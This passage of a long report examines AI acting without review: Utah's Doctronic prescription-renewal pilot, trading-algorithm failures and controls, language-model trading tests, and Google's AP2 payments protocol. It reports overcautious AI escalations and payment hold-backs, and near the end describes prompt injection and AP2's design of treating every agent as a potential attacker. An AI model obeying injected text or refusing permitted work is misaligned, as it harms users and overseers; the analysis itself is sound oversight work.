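None of this is certain to help him. He feels well, so he has no reason to ask for a doctor. The pharmacist sees an ordinary renewal at the usual dose. Surescripts holds prescription records but not laboratory results. The AI asks whether he has had his blood test, and he truthfully says yes. The renewal goes through unless the AI also asks for the result and he knows it. Doctronic has a second language model review every conversation for errors, but that model would read the same answers and get no more information about his potassium.

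### The 192 drugs

The contract's list includes vitamin D, melatonin and paracetamol, which people can buy without a prescription. It also includes drugs that need more care, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, as well as antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes tablets and the steroid prednisone. A few entries, such as the cough medicine benzonatate, are not usually long-term treatments.

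The protocol excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company had also left out all injectable drugs for safety. He hopes to add some of them, including the diabetes and weight-loss drugs known as GLP-1s, once the system is proven. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considers most of the drugs the protocol allows low-risk. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she warns of "scope creep", in which people agree to one use of AI and soon find they have allowed much more.

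The list includes some drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, although the Office has written that it leaves them out. Lisinopril, spironolactone and levothyroxine are all on it. Doctors normally check potassium and kidney function in patients who take either of the first two, and thyroid levels in patients who take levothyroxine. The list does leave out warfarin and lithium, two common drugs that need regular blood tests.

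The state has since removed two drugs: butalbital, a sedative in a headache remedy, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

### Which phase is Doctronic in?

The original protocol had three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to approve each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI would send renewals itself and doctors would review all of them afterwards. From then on, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

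The contract lists several things to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Its only numerical condition for moving to phase two is 250 patients, which is too few to reveal uncommon errors. State officials later said they would want to see consistent safety before letting the AI advance.

Press accounts of the phases conflict. In January 2026 Medical Economics gave the threshold as 250 per class of drug, while the signed contract set it at 250 patients in total. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the difference by describing an amendment. Each group of medications now advances separately, once doctors have approved 250 prescriptions within it and the Office gives permission. The drug list has nine classes. If these are the groups officials mean, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can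 renew everything on the list by itself. Blood-pressure drugs would probably reach 250 approvals long before eye drops.

Fierce Healthcare describes a different second phase, in which the company would check a 10% sample. Neither the contract nor the state's later descriptions support this. In April, officials still described phase two as clinicians reviewing each prescription soon after it goes out.

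Doctronic stayed in phase one for much longer than the early publicity suggested. In April the state confirmed that doctors were approving every renewal, and Fierce Healthcare reported that the company was still in phase one about seven months after the January announcement. In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The contract's original term ended in October 2026. In that month's version of the *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office said it would have to decide whether to continue, and it did not mention any group of drugs that had reached phase two.

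Utah formally gave the AI an executive role, but for at least most of the first year it acted only as an adviser. The published results come from that period, so they show how often doctors agreed with the AI's recommendations but not what happens to patients when it acts alone.

### Evidence from urgent care

Doctronic's application relied on a comparison of its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations. Pavelle and his co-founder, the surgeon Adam Oskowitz, helped write the study. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases (all but 95), and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2% (all but 4). Expert reviewers preferred the AI's answer in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed.

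These figures are good, but they come from urgent care and don't measure how well AI handles renewals. A patient in urgent care has a new complaint, such as a sore throat or a painful bladder, and the clinician has to diagnose it and choose a treatment, often a short one. Many such complaints lead to much the same treatment whichever diagnosis is right, which may be why the plans agreed so much more often than the diagnoses did. In a renewal, somebody has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The task is to check whether anything has changed since then, and the answer may be in a blood test or a hospital letter that the patient never mentions.

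A system could therefore do very well on 500 sore throats and still wrongly renew the lisinopril. The study also measured agreement with clinicians, not whether patients got better. Deseret News reported the company's 99% figure in its story about the launch, and readers could easily have thought it was a result about renewals.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Converted to 100 typical requests, they look like this:

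| What happened | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | about 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor approved | about 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor approved | about 2 |
| AI escalated the request, and a doctor agreed that this was right | about 19 |
| AI escalated the request, and a doctor thought it too cautious | about 9 |

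The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When she disagreed, she usually wanted something more, such as a laboratory result to confirm that the drug was still safe, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed the case. Between them, the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors agreed 69% of the time.

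The 97% is the least informative of these numbers. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first hesitated, and could then side with the AI. Nobody reported a second review of the 66 renewals that the first doctor accepted, where another reviewer might have found a mistake. The second review could therefore only raise the AI's score. Both doctors also judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about potassium, they could still approve the lisinopril, and the case would count as a success.

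The doctors worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. In Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the Medical Licensing Board, officials report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a reasonable benchmark, since doctors differ about renewals. But two reviewers may agree and both be wrong if they are missing the same test result.

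The results give some reassurance about gross errors. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, though the Office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

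Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests, now that it knew which escalations were too cautious. If the change affected only those 9 requests in every 100, patients would get their tablets sooner with no loss of safety. More likely, the retuned system would also approve some of the 19 that doctors thought it was right to escalate. State officials welcomed the overcaution and said they were in no hurry to reduce it.

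### The licensing board's objection

Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division on licensing doctors, did not hear about the pilot until it was live. Doctronic had promised in its application to share results with the board and had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn, but nobody had asked the board whether the pilot should start.

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, a patient may spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them. They wanted people with medical training to review all such proposals before any pilot begins.

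The state refused the next day. The heads of both agencies signed the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main argument was that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Several medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch, and it included many of their suggestions. The two directors reminded the board that its role was advisory and, in a footnote, complained that members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

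This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because a doctor was still checking the AI's decisions before they reached the patient. It did not address the board's larger fear of what would happen when AI renewed prescriptions without a doctor, because phase two is designed to remove that check.

Others shared the board's concern. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, acknowledged that doctors were reviewing renewals for now, but it opposed letting an AI approve a renewal before a doctor had reviewed it. It pointed out that doctors sometimes discover that a patient is getting worse when they handle a refill request. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the Office in May that renewal is not an administrative exercise that can safely be treated as low-risk.

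Doctronic argues that many doctors already renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that people who can't get a renewal may go without their drug. Both points are fair, and they justify comparing the AI with ordinary practice, including its lapses, rather than with an ideal doctor who has unlimited time. The pilot's published results don't allow that comparison because they include no group of patients who renewed in the usual way.

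The dispute changed how Utah reviews proposals. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office, and officials have asked it to help assess about 40 new proposals. A separate panel of clinicians and researchers, whose members are named on the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* page, also reviews each proposal and suggests safeguards.

### Should the AI have to see the patient's record?

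Critics of the pilot had also complained that Doctronic could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. Officials took this complaint seriously in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). A pharmacy record lists the drugs a patient has collected, while a full health record may contain kidney tests, potassium levels, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a note that a hospital doctor has stopped the drug.

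They then pointed out that many people who renew prescriptions don't see all this either. Covering doctors often work through queues of refill requests with little time for each. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of up to a 30-day supply, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission.

But the memorandum also contains a good objection to that argument. An emergency doctor without the record can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember him, but a text conversation with an AI offers neither. The risks also differ, because Doctronic treats long-term illness, where changes over time matter most. The same reasoning counts against the company's 500 urgent-care cases, although officials did not apply it to them.

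The Office considered three options:

- Under option A, Doctronic could renew a drug only if it had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free video appointment with one of its clinicians.
- Under option B, it would have to recommend one of these on the first or second visit, but a patient could decline both and give a reason.
- Option C would leave the pilot as it was.

Officials chose option B. They worried that a strict rule would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But option A would have offered those people a free video appointment, so it would have excluded only patients who had no accessible record and refused to speak to a clinician. Officials also reasoned that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, and that doctors were reviewing every renewal in phase one. However,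 the list excludes fewer of those medicines than they supposed, and doctors review every renewal only during phase one.

Their stronger argument was that missed medication does harm. One estimate links it to 125,000 American deaths a year, and a strict rule that left people without tablets could do more damage than it prevented. It is unclear how much the pilot can help, though. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, but that figure includes patients who cannot afford their medicine, and quicker renewals would not help them much.

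The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for certain drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask the patient about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and pass any worrying answer to a doctor. The patient would start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year, and have current laboratory results on file. The AI could not renew short courses of steroids.

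The Office wanted patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that increases urination, to have a basic metabolic panel on file within 30 days of the first refill. This common blood test measures potassium and kidney function. It would very likely have caught the man's problem, but the Office did not propose it for lisinopril.

The state's slides for the board list better record requirements and clearer procedures for certain drugs among its improvements to the pilot. The *Frequently Asked Questions*, where the Office describes changes to the contract, lists only the new threshold for phase two and the removal of butalbital and flecainide.

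### Acne, psychiatric drugs and physical therapy

Utah had already approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Its agreement sets numerical thresholds, which Doctronic's lacks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors have to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, before it can advance. If the state counted agreement in the same way for Doctronic, its 91% and 97% would both fall short of the first threshold.

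On 5 October 2026 Utah announced a larger programme that covers prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Three of the new pilots could eventually deliver care plans or drugs without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness will assess women after childbirth, screen them for symptoms and prescribe exercises. Nolla Health goes further than the renewal services because its AI can diagnose a condition and issue the first prescription for it.

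Nolla's AI can treat only mild to moderate acne in adults, and only with drugs that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order tablets, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Automatic rules block or escalate a case if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the treatment.

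The Office describes three stages of oversight for Nolla:

1. Two independent doctors with Utah licences must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. If doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the AI has not missed a single hard stop, Nolla can apply to move to a weekly review after the event.
3. In the long run, doctors check at least 10% of cases each month, plus every case in which someone reports harm or a clinician disagrees.

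The stages follow the same order as Doctronic's. In the second stage, the AI would for the first time act before a doctor has seen the case.

Writing a first prescription is a bigger legal step than renewing one, but Nolla's task may be medically safer. A mistaken renewal of apixaban can cause a fatal bleed. If the AI picks the wrong cream, the likely result is sore skin or acne that doesn't clear up, and the patient can stop using it. The main exception is pregnancy, where the rule protects a patient only if she knows she is pregnant and tells the AI.

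Nolla's pilot also has clearer rules for ending the AI's autonomy. The company must tell the state within 24 hours about any critical system failure, data breach or severe injury, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription. Under Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla's parent company, the pilot's 12 months begin when the service opens to patients. Doctronic's 12 months began when it signed its agreement, so it lost about two months before it had any patients.

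The state now plans to supplement the companies' figures with outside checks. Independent auditors and academic health organisations will examine de-identified decision logs and try to make the safeguards fail. Outside clinical and technical reviewers will assess new applicants before they start. The Office has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organisations to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The panel of clinicians that advises the Office on proposals includes staff from the University of Utah and Intermountain, so the advisers are not entirely separate from the organisations taking part.

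### Other states and a permanent law

Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have instead introduced bills to formally license AI medical services. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reports that states are moving ahead partly because federal regulation has stalled. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told her that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, rather than policy.

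Utah may soon replace its temporary promises with a law. On 24 November 2026 the Office published draft wording that it had developed with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of clinical AI. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed clinician decides to. A "directive" system acts under an approved written protocol, and a clinician reviews the action afterwards. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

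Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a clinician evaluates each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's first phase could qualify as assistive, and its second looks directive. In the third, at least 90% of renewals would happen without a doctor ever seeing them, so that phase is closest to the autonomous class.

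## What did automated trading teach about limits and stop controls?

Utah is still deciding how far medical software may act without review, but software has acted without review in financial markets for decades. By the 1980s, brokers' programs were sending baskets of orders to the New York Stock Exchange, and by 2010 programs accounted for most trading in US shares. Few of them used anything people would now call AI. Their failures are unusually well documented because exchanges time-stamp every order, which let investigators reconstruct events almost second by second.

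### From a recommended portfolio to a managed one

Robo-advisers gave ordinary savers a program that trades for them. Betterment and Wealthfront, two American firms that launched their services around 2010, ask a customer about his income, goals and attitude to losses, and a program then picks a mix of low-cost funds. The customer signs an agreement that gives the firm *discretionary* authority, which lets it trade in his account without asking each time. With a purely advisory service, he would have to buy the funds himself. The program invests his deposits and sells part of any holding that has outgrown its planned share. It may also replace funds that have fallen in value with similar ones, so that he can set the loss against his tax.

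This was a small legal step because human managers already held discretionary authority under the same US law. Nobody had to waive a licensing rule, as Utah did for Doctronic. The program is also tightly limited, since it chooses from a short list of funds and can normally send the money only to the customer.

Narrow authority makes sudden large losses less likely, but it does not prevent small errors that nobody notices. In 2023 Betterment paid $9 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The firm had told customers that its software checked their accounts every day for losses that could lower their taxes. It then switched to checking every other day without telling them, and programming errors stopped the software from using some losses at all. Over several years, more than 25,000 accounts missed about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly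 $160 each, and no single trade was large or unusual enough to trigger a limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains how the router went wrong.

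Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders even after the customer's order was full.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new stock exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers meant to delete the old Power Peg code and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight didn't require such a check.

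| New York time, 1 August 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's computers start e-mailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". They send 97 such messages before trading opens. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Seven servers handle the new orders correctly. The eighth runs Power Peg and keeps sending orders. |
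| Just after 9:30 | Senior staff see a huge position building up in an account for unmatched trades, but can't quickly tell where it is coming from. |
| Before 10:15 | Engineers look for the fault while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, which then start running Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders. |

The router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, averaging almost 1,500 a second. Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors also traded at prices distorted by the error.

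A second technician could have prevented this by comparing the servers, and anyone who understood the e-mails had almost an hour and a half to act. Once trading began, the best protection would have been a program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It could have stopped the router within seconds, even if nobody knew what was wrong. Knight did have checks against mistaken orders, but most of them came before the router, where they examined the customers' original 212 orders and correctly found nothing wrong. The router had a price cap, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened.

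A limit on the firm's total position would have worked almost as well. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have taken effect almost at once. But it was not a hard limit, because Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Staff had to remember the figure while watching a screen that did not display it and lagged when trading was heavy.

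Knight also had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to find the cause while the firm lost about $10 million a minute. Earlier, in October 2011, one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders.

### When every program does its job

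A trading program contributed to the flash crash of 6 May 2010 while working as designed. According to a joint report by SEC and futures-market officials, a fund company set the program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

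At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back and the futures price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. The Dow Jones index reached its low about two minutes after the pause, roughly 1,000 points below the previous day's close, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. Economists still disagree about how much the fund's program contributed. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing fake orders that day.

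A price floor in the fund's program would have stopped that program from selling, but not the other programs from reacting to one another, and none of the firms could see the whole pattern. An exchange can pause everyone who trades on it, though the pause in futures did not halt trading in shares.

### Limits before the order and brakes after it

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders of an unreasonable size or price, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer can't loosen them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls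 comply.

According to Mondaq, each broker sets its own thresholds using what SEC staff call "reasonable business judgment". The financial limits are meant to contain the broker's exposure, not to protect customers from bad investments, so an agent could lose a customer's last $5,000 through a series of ordinary trades without breaching any limit.

This rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

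European rules cover more stages of a program's life. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must test a trading program away from the live market, and someone designated by senior managers must authorise its release. Before release, the firm must set limits on how many securities the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of markets it uses. Every year, the firm must test its systems at twice the busiest level of the previous six months. It must also record each material software change, who made it and who approved it.

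These release and testing duties apply only to programs that lead to an order being carried out. A program that recommends trades for a person to place is exempt, much as US law exempts some software that only advises doctors. Unlike the FDA's exemption, this one doesn't depend on whether the user can review the reasons for a recommendation.

The same regulation requires a *kill function*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all untraded orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) considers this essential when a program goes wrong, though it does not require a single button for everything. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades or stop a program from sending new orders. Knight would also have needed to disconnect its router to prevent that.

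Exchanges have their own controls. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 pauses all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall can pause it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Since 2013, each stock has also had a price band based on its average price over the previous five minutes. Trades outside the band cannot go through, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

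European trading venues must be able to cancel a member's waiting orders at the member's request, or when the order book contains mistaken duplicates. They can also revoke completed trades if their own systems malfunction, according to the FCA's copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017).

| Control | When it acts | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and authorisation | Before the program trades at all | Judge the tests and approve the release |
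| Pre-trade limit | Before an order reaches the exchange | Set the limit in advance |
| Price band | After an order arrives, before it trades | Nothing at the time |
| Circuit breaker | After prices have moved | Nothing to start it, but traders can use the pause to think |
| Kill function | After an order goes out, before it trades | Usually decide to use it |
| Live monitoring | While trading continues | Notice the alert and respond |
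| Cancelling trades | After the trade | Decide which trades to cancel |

Knight relied on live monitoring, which needs a quick human response, but the fault produced 1,500 trades a second. The exchanges gave Knight little help because automatic pauses for single stocks did not then apply in the first 15 minutes of trading, and officials cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved.

### Language models as cash managers and traders

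Banks settle large payments to one another through accounts at the central bank. A cash manager decides how much money to keep there and which payments to send first. Holding too much is costly, and holding too little delays payments. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model simplified versions of these decisions.

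In the easiest test, the model had $10, two $1 payments waiting and a possible urgent payment of $10 in the next period. It held back the small payments in all ten runs. A second test added a likely inflow of $2, and the model gave the same answer in nine of ten runs. In the third, it had to decide how much to set aside for three periods, and its answers matched in eight of ten runs.

Consistent answers can still be poor ones. In the first test, the model held back both payments every time, even when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%. Aldasoro and Desai regard this as prudence. But banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so if they all waited over such a small risk, payments could stall.

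In the third test, the model sensibly set aside $5, but in its reasoning it estimated the risk of having to borrow later at 0.045%. Based on the figures in the prompt, the risk was about 1.8%, or 40 times as high, because one missed inflow would be enough to leave the model short if the urgent payment arrived. A supervisor who checked only the decision would have approved it and missed the mistake in the reasoning.

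Aldasoro and Desai also asked ChatGPT's agent mode to fill in an online form with similar questions. It finished the form without help and tended to ask for a human when something looked wrong, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. No money moved in any of these tests. According to Payment Expert (2026), the International Monetary Fund describes agents in payments and treasury work as experimental and warns that agents relying on similar models could act in unison.

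In autumn 2025, the AI research company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models traded cryptocurrencies with real money for just over two weeks. Each model received $10,000 and the same instructions. Four lost money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max down to $4,126 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Together the models lost about 30% of their $60,000.

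One run in one volatile market isn't enough to separate skill from luck, and the leading AI companies have since released much stronger models. The contest's founder, Jay Azhang, admitted in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* that language models handle series of numbers poorly and that he had given them nothing else. The total loss was small because Nof1 gave each model only $10,000 to trade.

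Robinhood offers its customers the same protection. When Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents in May, it confined each agent to a separate account holding only what the customer had put there. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. In September the company began offering ready-made agents, built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer can cap the size of trades or require the agent to ask before each one, but both controls are optional.

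Without these options, the customer can only watch, and may be asleep during the trading, since Robinhood advertises strategies that run overnight. A notification is no use until the customer wakes up. Robinhood acknowledges in its risk warning that agents' trading may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time, and that it does not supervise the outside agents customers connect.

The early figures measure how much people use the agents, not how well the agents trade. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, mostly to experiment. By late September there were over 150,000, and Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. If all of this activity came from those accounts, each would average about 200 transactions a day, so the count probably includes requests for information as well as trades.

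Other firms set different limits. Coinbase lets AI assistants trade and pay within limits that the user sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that Charles Schwab is testing a way for traders to link a model to its systems, but bars the model from moving clients' funds. That bar matters because a customer can sell a badly chosen share, but may never recover money that has left the account. An ordinary cap on transfer size would have stopped a trading bot from sending someone $250,000 instead of a small tip, a mistake described in Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

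The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, is more cautious than Robinhood. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA's latest annual report suggests, but does not require, that firms deny agents access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, keep detailed logs and make clear who can shut an agent down.

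### What carries over to prescriptions and payments

Some trading controls would work in medicine with little change. A pharmacy network could reject duplicate prescriptions and abnormal doses automatically, as a broker rejects bad orders. Fixed code could also compare the number of prescription renewals an AI issues with the number of patients who asked for one. This check would catch a fault like Knight's, in which one request set off thousands of actions.

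The European rules on software changes would also be useful. If they applied to Doctronic, a designated person would have to review any retuning of its AI before it took effect, and the company would have to record who approved it.

None of these controls would help the man with rising potassium, because they catch requests that are abnormal in size or number, and his is a single request for the usual dose.

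Trouble in markets also becomes public quickly. Knight's orders moved share prices within minutes, and anyone watching those stocks could see it. There is no comparable signal when an AI renews the wrong drug. Control-IQ comes closest, because its glucose sensor can trigger an automatic stop. Most prescriptions have no such sensor, so nothing would trigger a stop.

Limits are also easier to set in finance, where exposure can be measured in money. A broker can add up its exposure across thousands of stocks and stop at a chosen total. Adding renewals of vitamin D to renewals of apixaban gives no meaningful total, so clinicians would have to set limits drug by drug. Stopping does less harm in markets too, since most investors can wait out a five-minute pause more easily than patients can wait for their tablets.

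Consumer payments fall between the two. They are measured in money, so caps and running totals work, and a bank can compare each bill with earlier ones. A rule that held any bill more than 50% above its usual level would stop the £900 electricity payment, but not a £90 payment to a fraudster posing as the electricity company. There is also no exchange to cancel the fraudulent payment afterwards.

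## How can an AI be given authority to spend someone's money?

Online payments usually need a person there to approve them. A shopper chooses the goods, sees the total and clicks "buy", and her bank may then ask for a fingerprint or a code from her phone. UK and European rules often require two such proofs of identity. They also tie her approval to a particular amount and payee, so a criminal who intercepts it can't use it to pay somebody else. Many shops try to block automated buyers, because fraudsters and ticket touts have often used them.

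An agent that shops while its user is asleep can't supply her fingerprint to approve a payment. She could give it her card number and let it log in as her, but the bank would see only that the card details were correct. It couldn't tell whether she had asked for the purchase, the agent had misunderstood her or a thief had taken control of the agent. Nishant Kaushik is chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. He writes that today's payment systems offer little support for delegating authority to software, or for recording consent in a form that other computers can read.

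People already approve some payments in advance. A standing order sends a fixed sum to one payee on a set date, and a streaming service charges a stored card every month. In both cases the customer knows whom she is paying and for what. But a shopping agent may choose the product, the shop and the price after its user has left. She therefore has to approve a range of possible purchases, and somebody has to check that the agent's choice falls within it.

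### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules that any company can build into its software, in September 2025. Google has since given it to the FIDO Alliance to develop into a standard.

Version 0.2 of AP2 has two mandates, one for the order and one for the payment, and expresses the user's limits as constraints that fixed code can test. Many descriptions of AP2 still cover the first version, which had an Intent Mandate for purchases made while the user was away, a Cart Mandate for purchases the user approved on the spot, and a Payment Mandate for banks and card networks. That version fully supported only purchases with the user present. Its Intent Mandate could also include the agent's summary of the user's request in ordinary language, which fixed code cannot reliably interpret.

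AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

- The *shopping agent* finds the product, puts the order together and makes the purchase.
- The *trusted surface* is an ordinary program, such as a screen in a banking app, that shows the user what she is authorising and obtains her consent.
- The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, holds her payment details and releases them for a particular purchase.
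- The *merchant* is the shop.
- The *merchant payment processor* takes the payment for the shop.

The shopping agent will normally use a language model. The trusted surface must not use one, because a model could misdescribe the purchase and lead the user to consent to something they never wanted. The other three may use one to communicate, but they must run every check the protocol requires in fixed code.

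AP2 is this strict because, according to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent *prompt injection*, in which a model mistakes text in a web page or product listing for instructions. They therefore treat every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. Doctronic has a second language model look for the first one's mistakes, but Google's designers don't let any model do the checking, because whatever fooled the first model might also fool the second.

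### One purchase, step by step

The protocol relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the document since. The protocol also uses *hashes*, short codes that a program calculates from a document. If someone changes an order by one cent, its hash changes.

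When the user is present, the shop signs the finished order and the trusted surface shows it to her. If she approves, the surface signs two *closed* mandates, which cover only that order. The Checkout Mandate goes to the shop as evidence of what she agreed to buy, and the Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider as evidence of what she agreed to pay. Both contain the hash of the shop's order, so someone who stole the Payment Mandate could not use it for a different order. This adds little to an ordinary online purchase, and according to the specification, the shop's usual checkout would often work just as well.

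The mandates matter more when she is absent. Suppose a woman who takes a size 9 wants a certain running shoe. She will pay up to $120, trusts two shops, and wants the agent to give up after 48 hours. Based on AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

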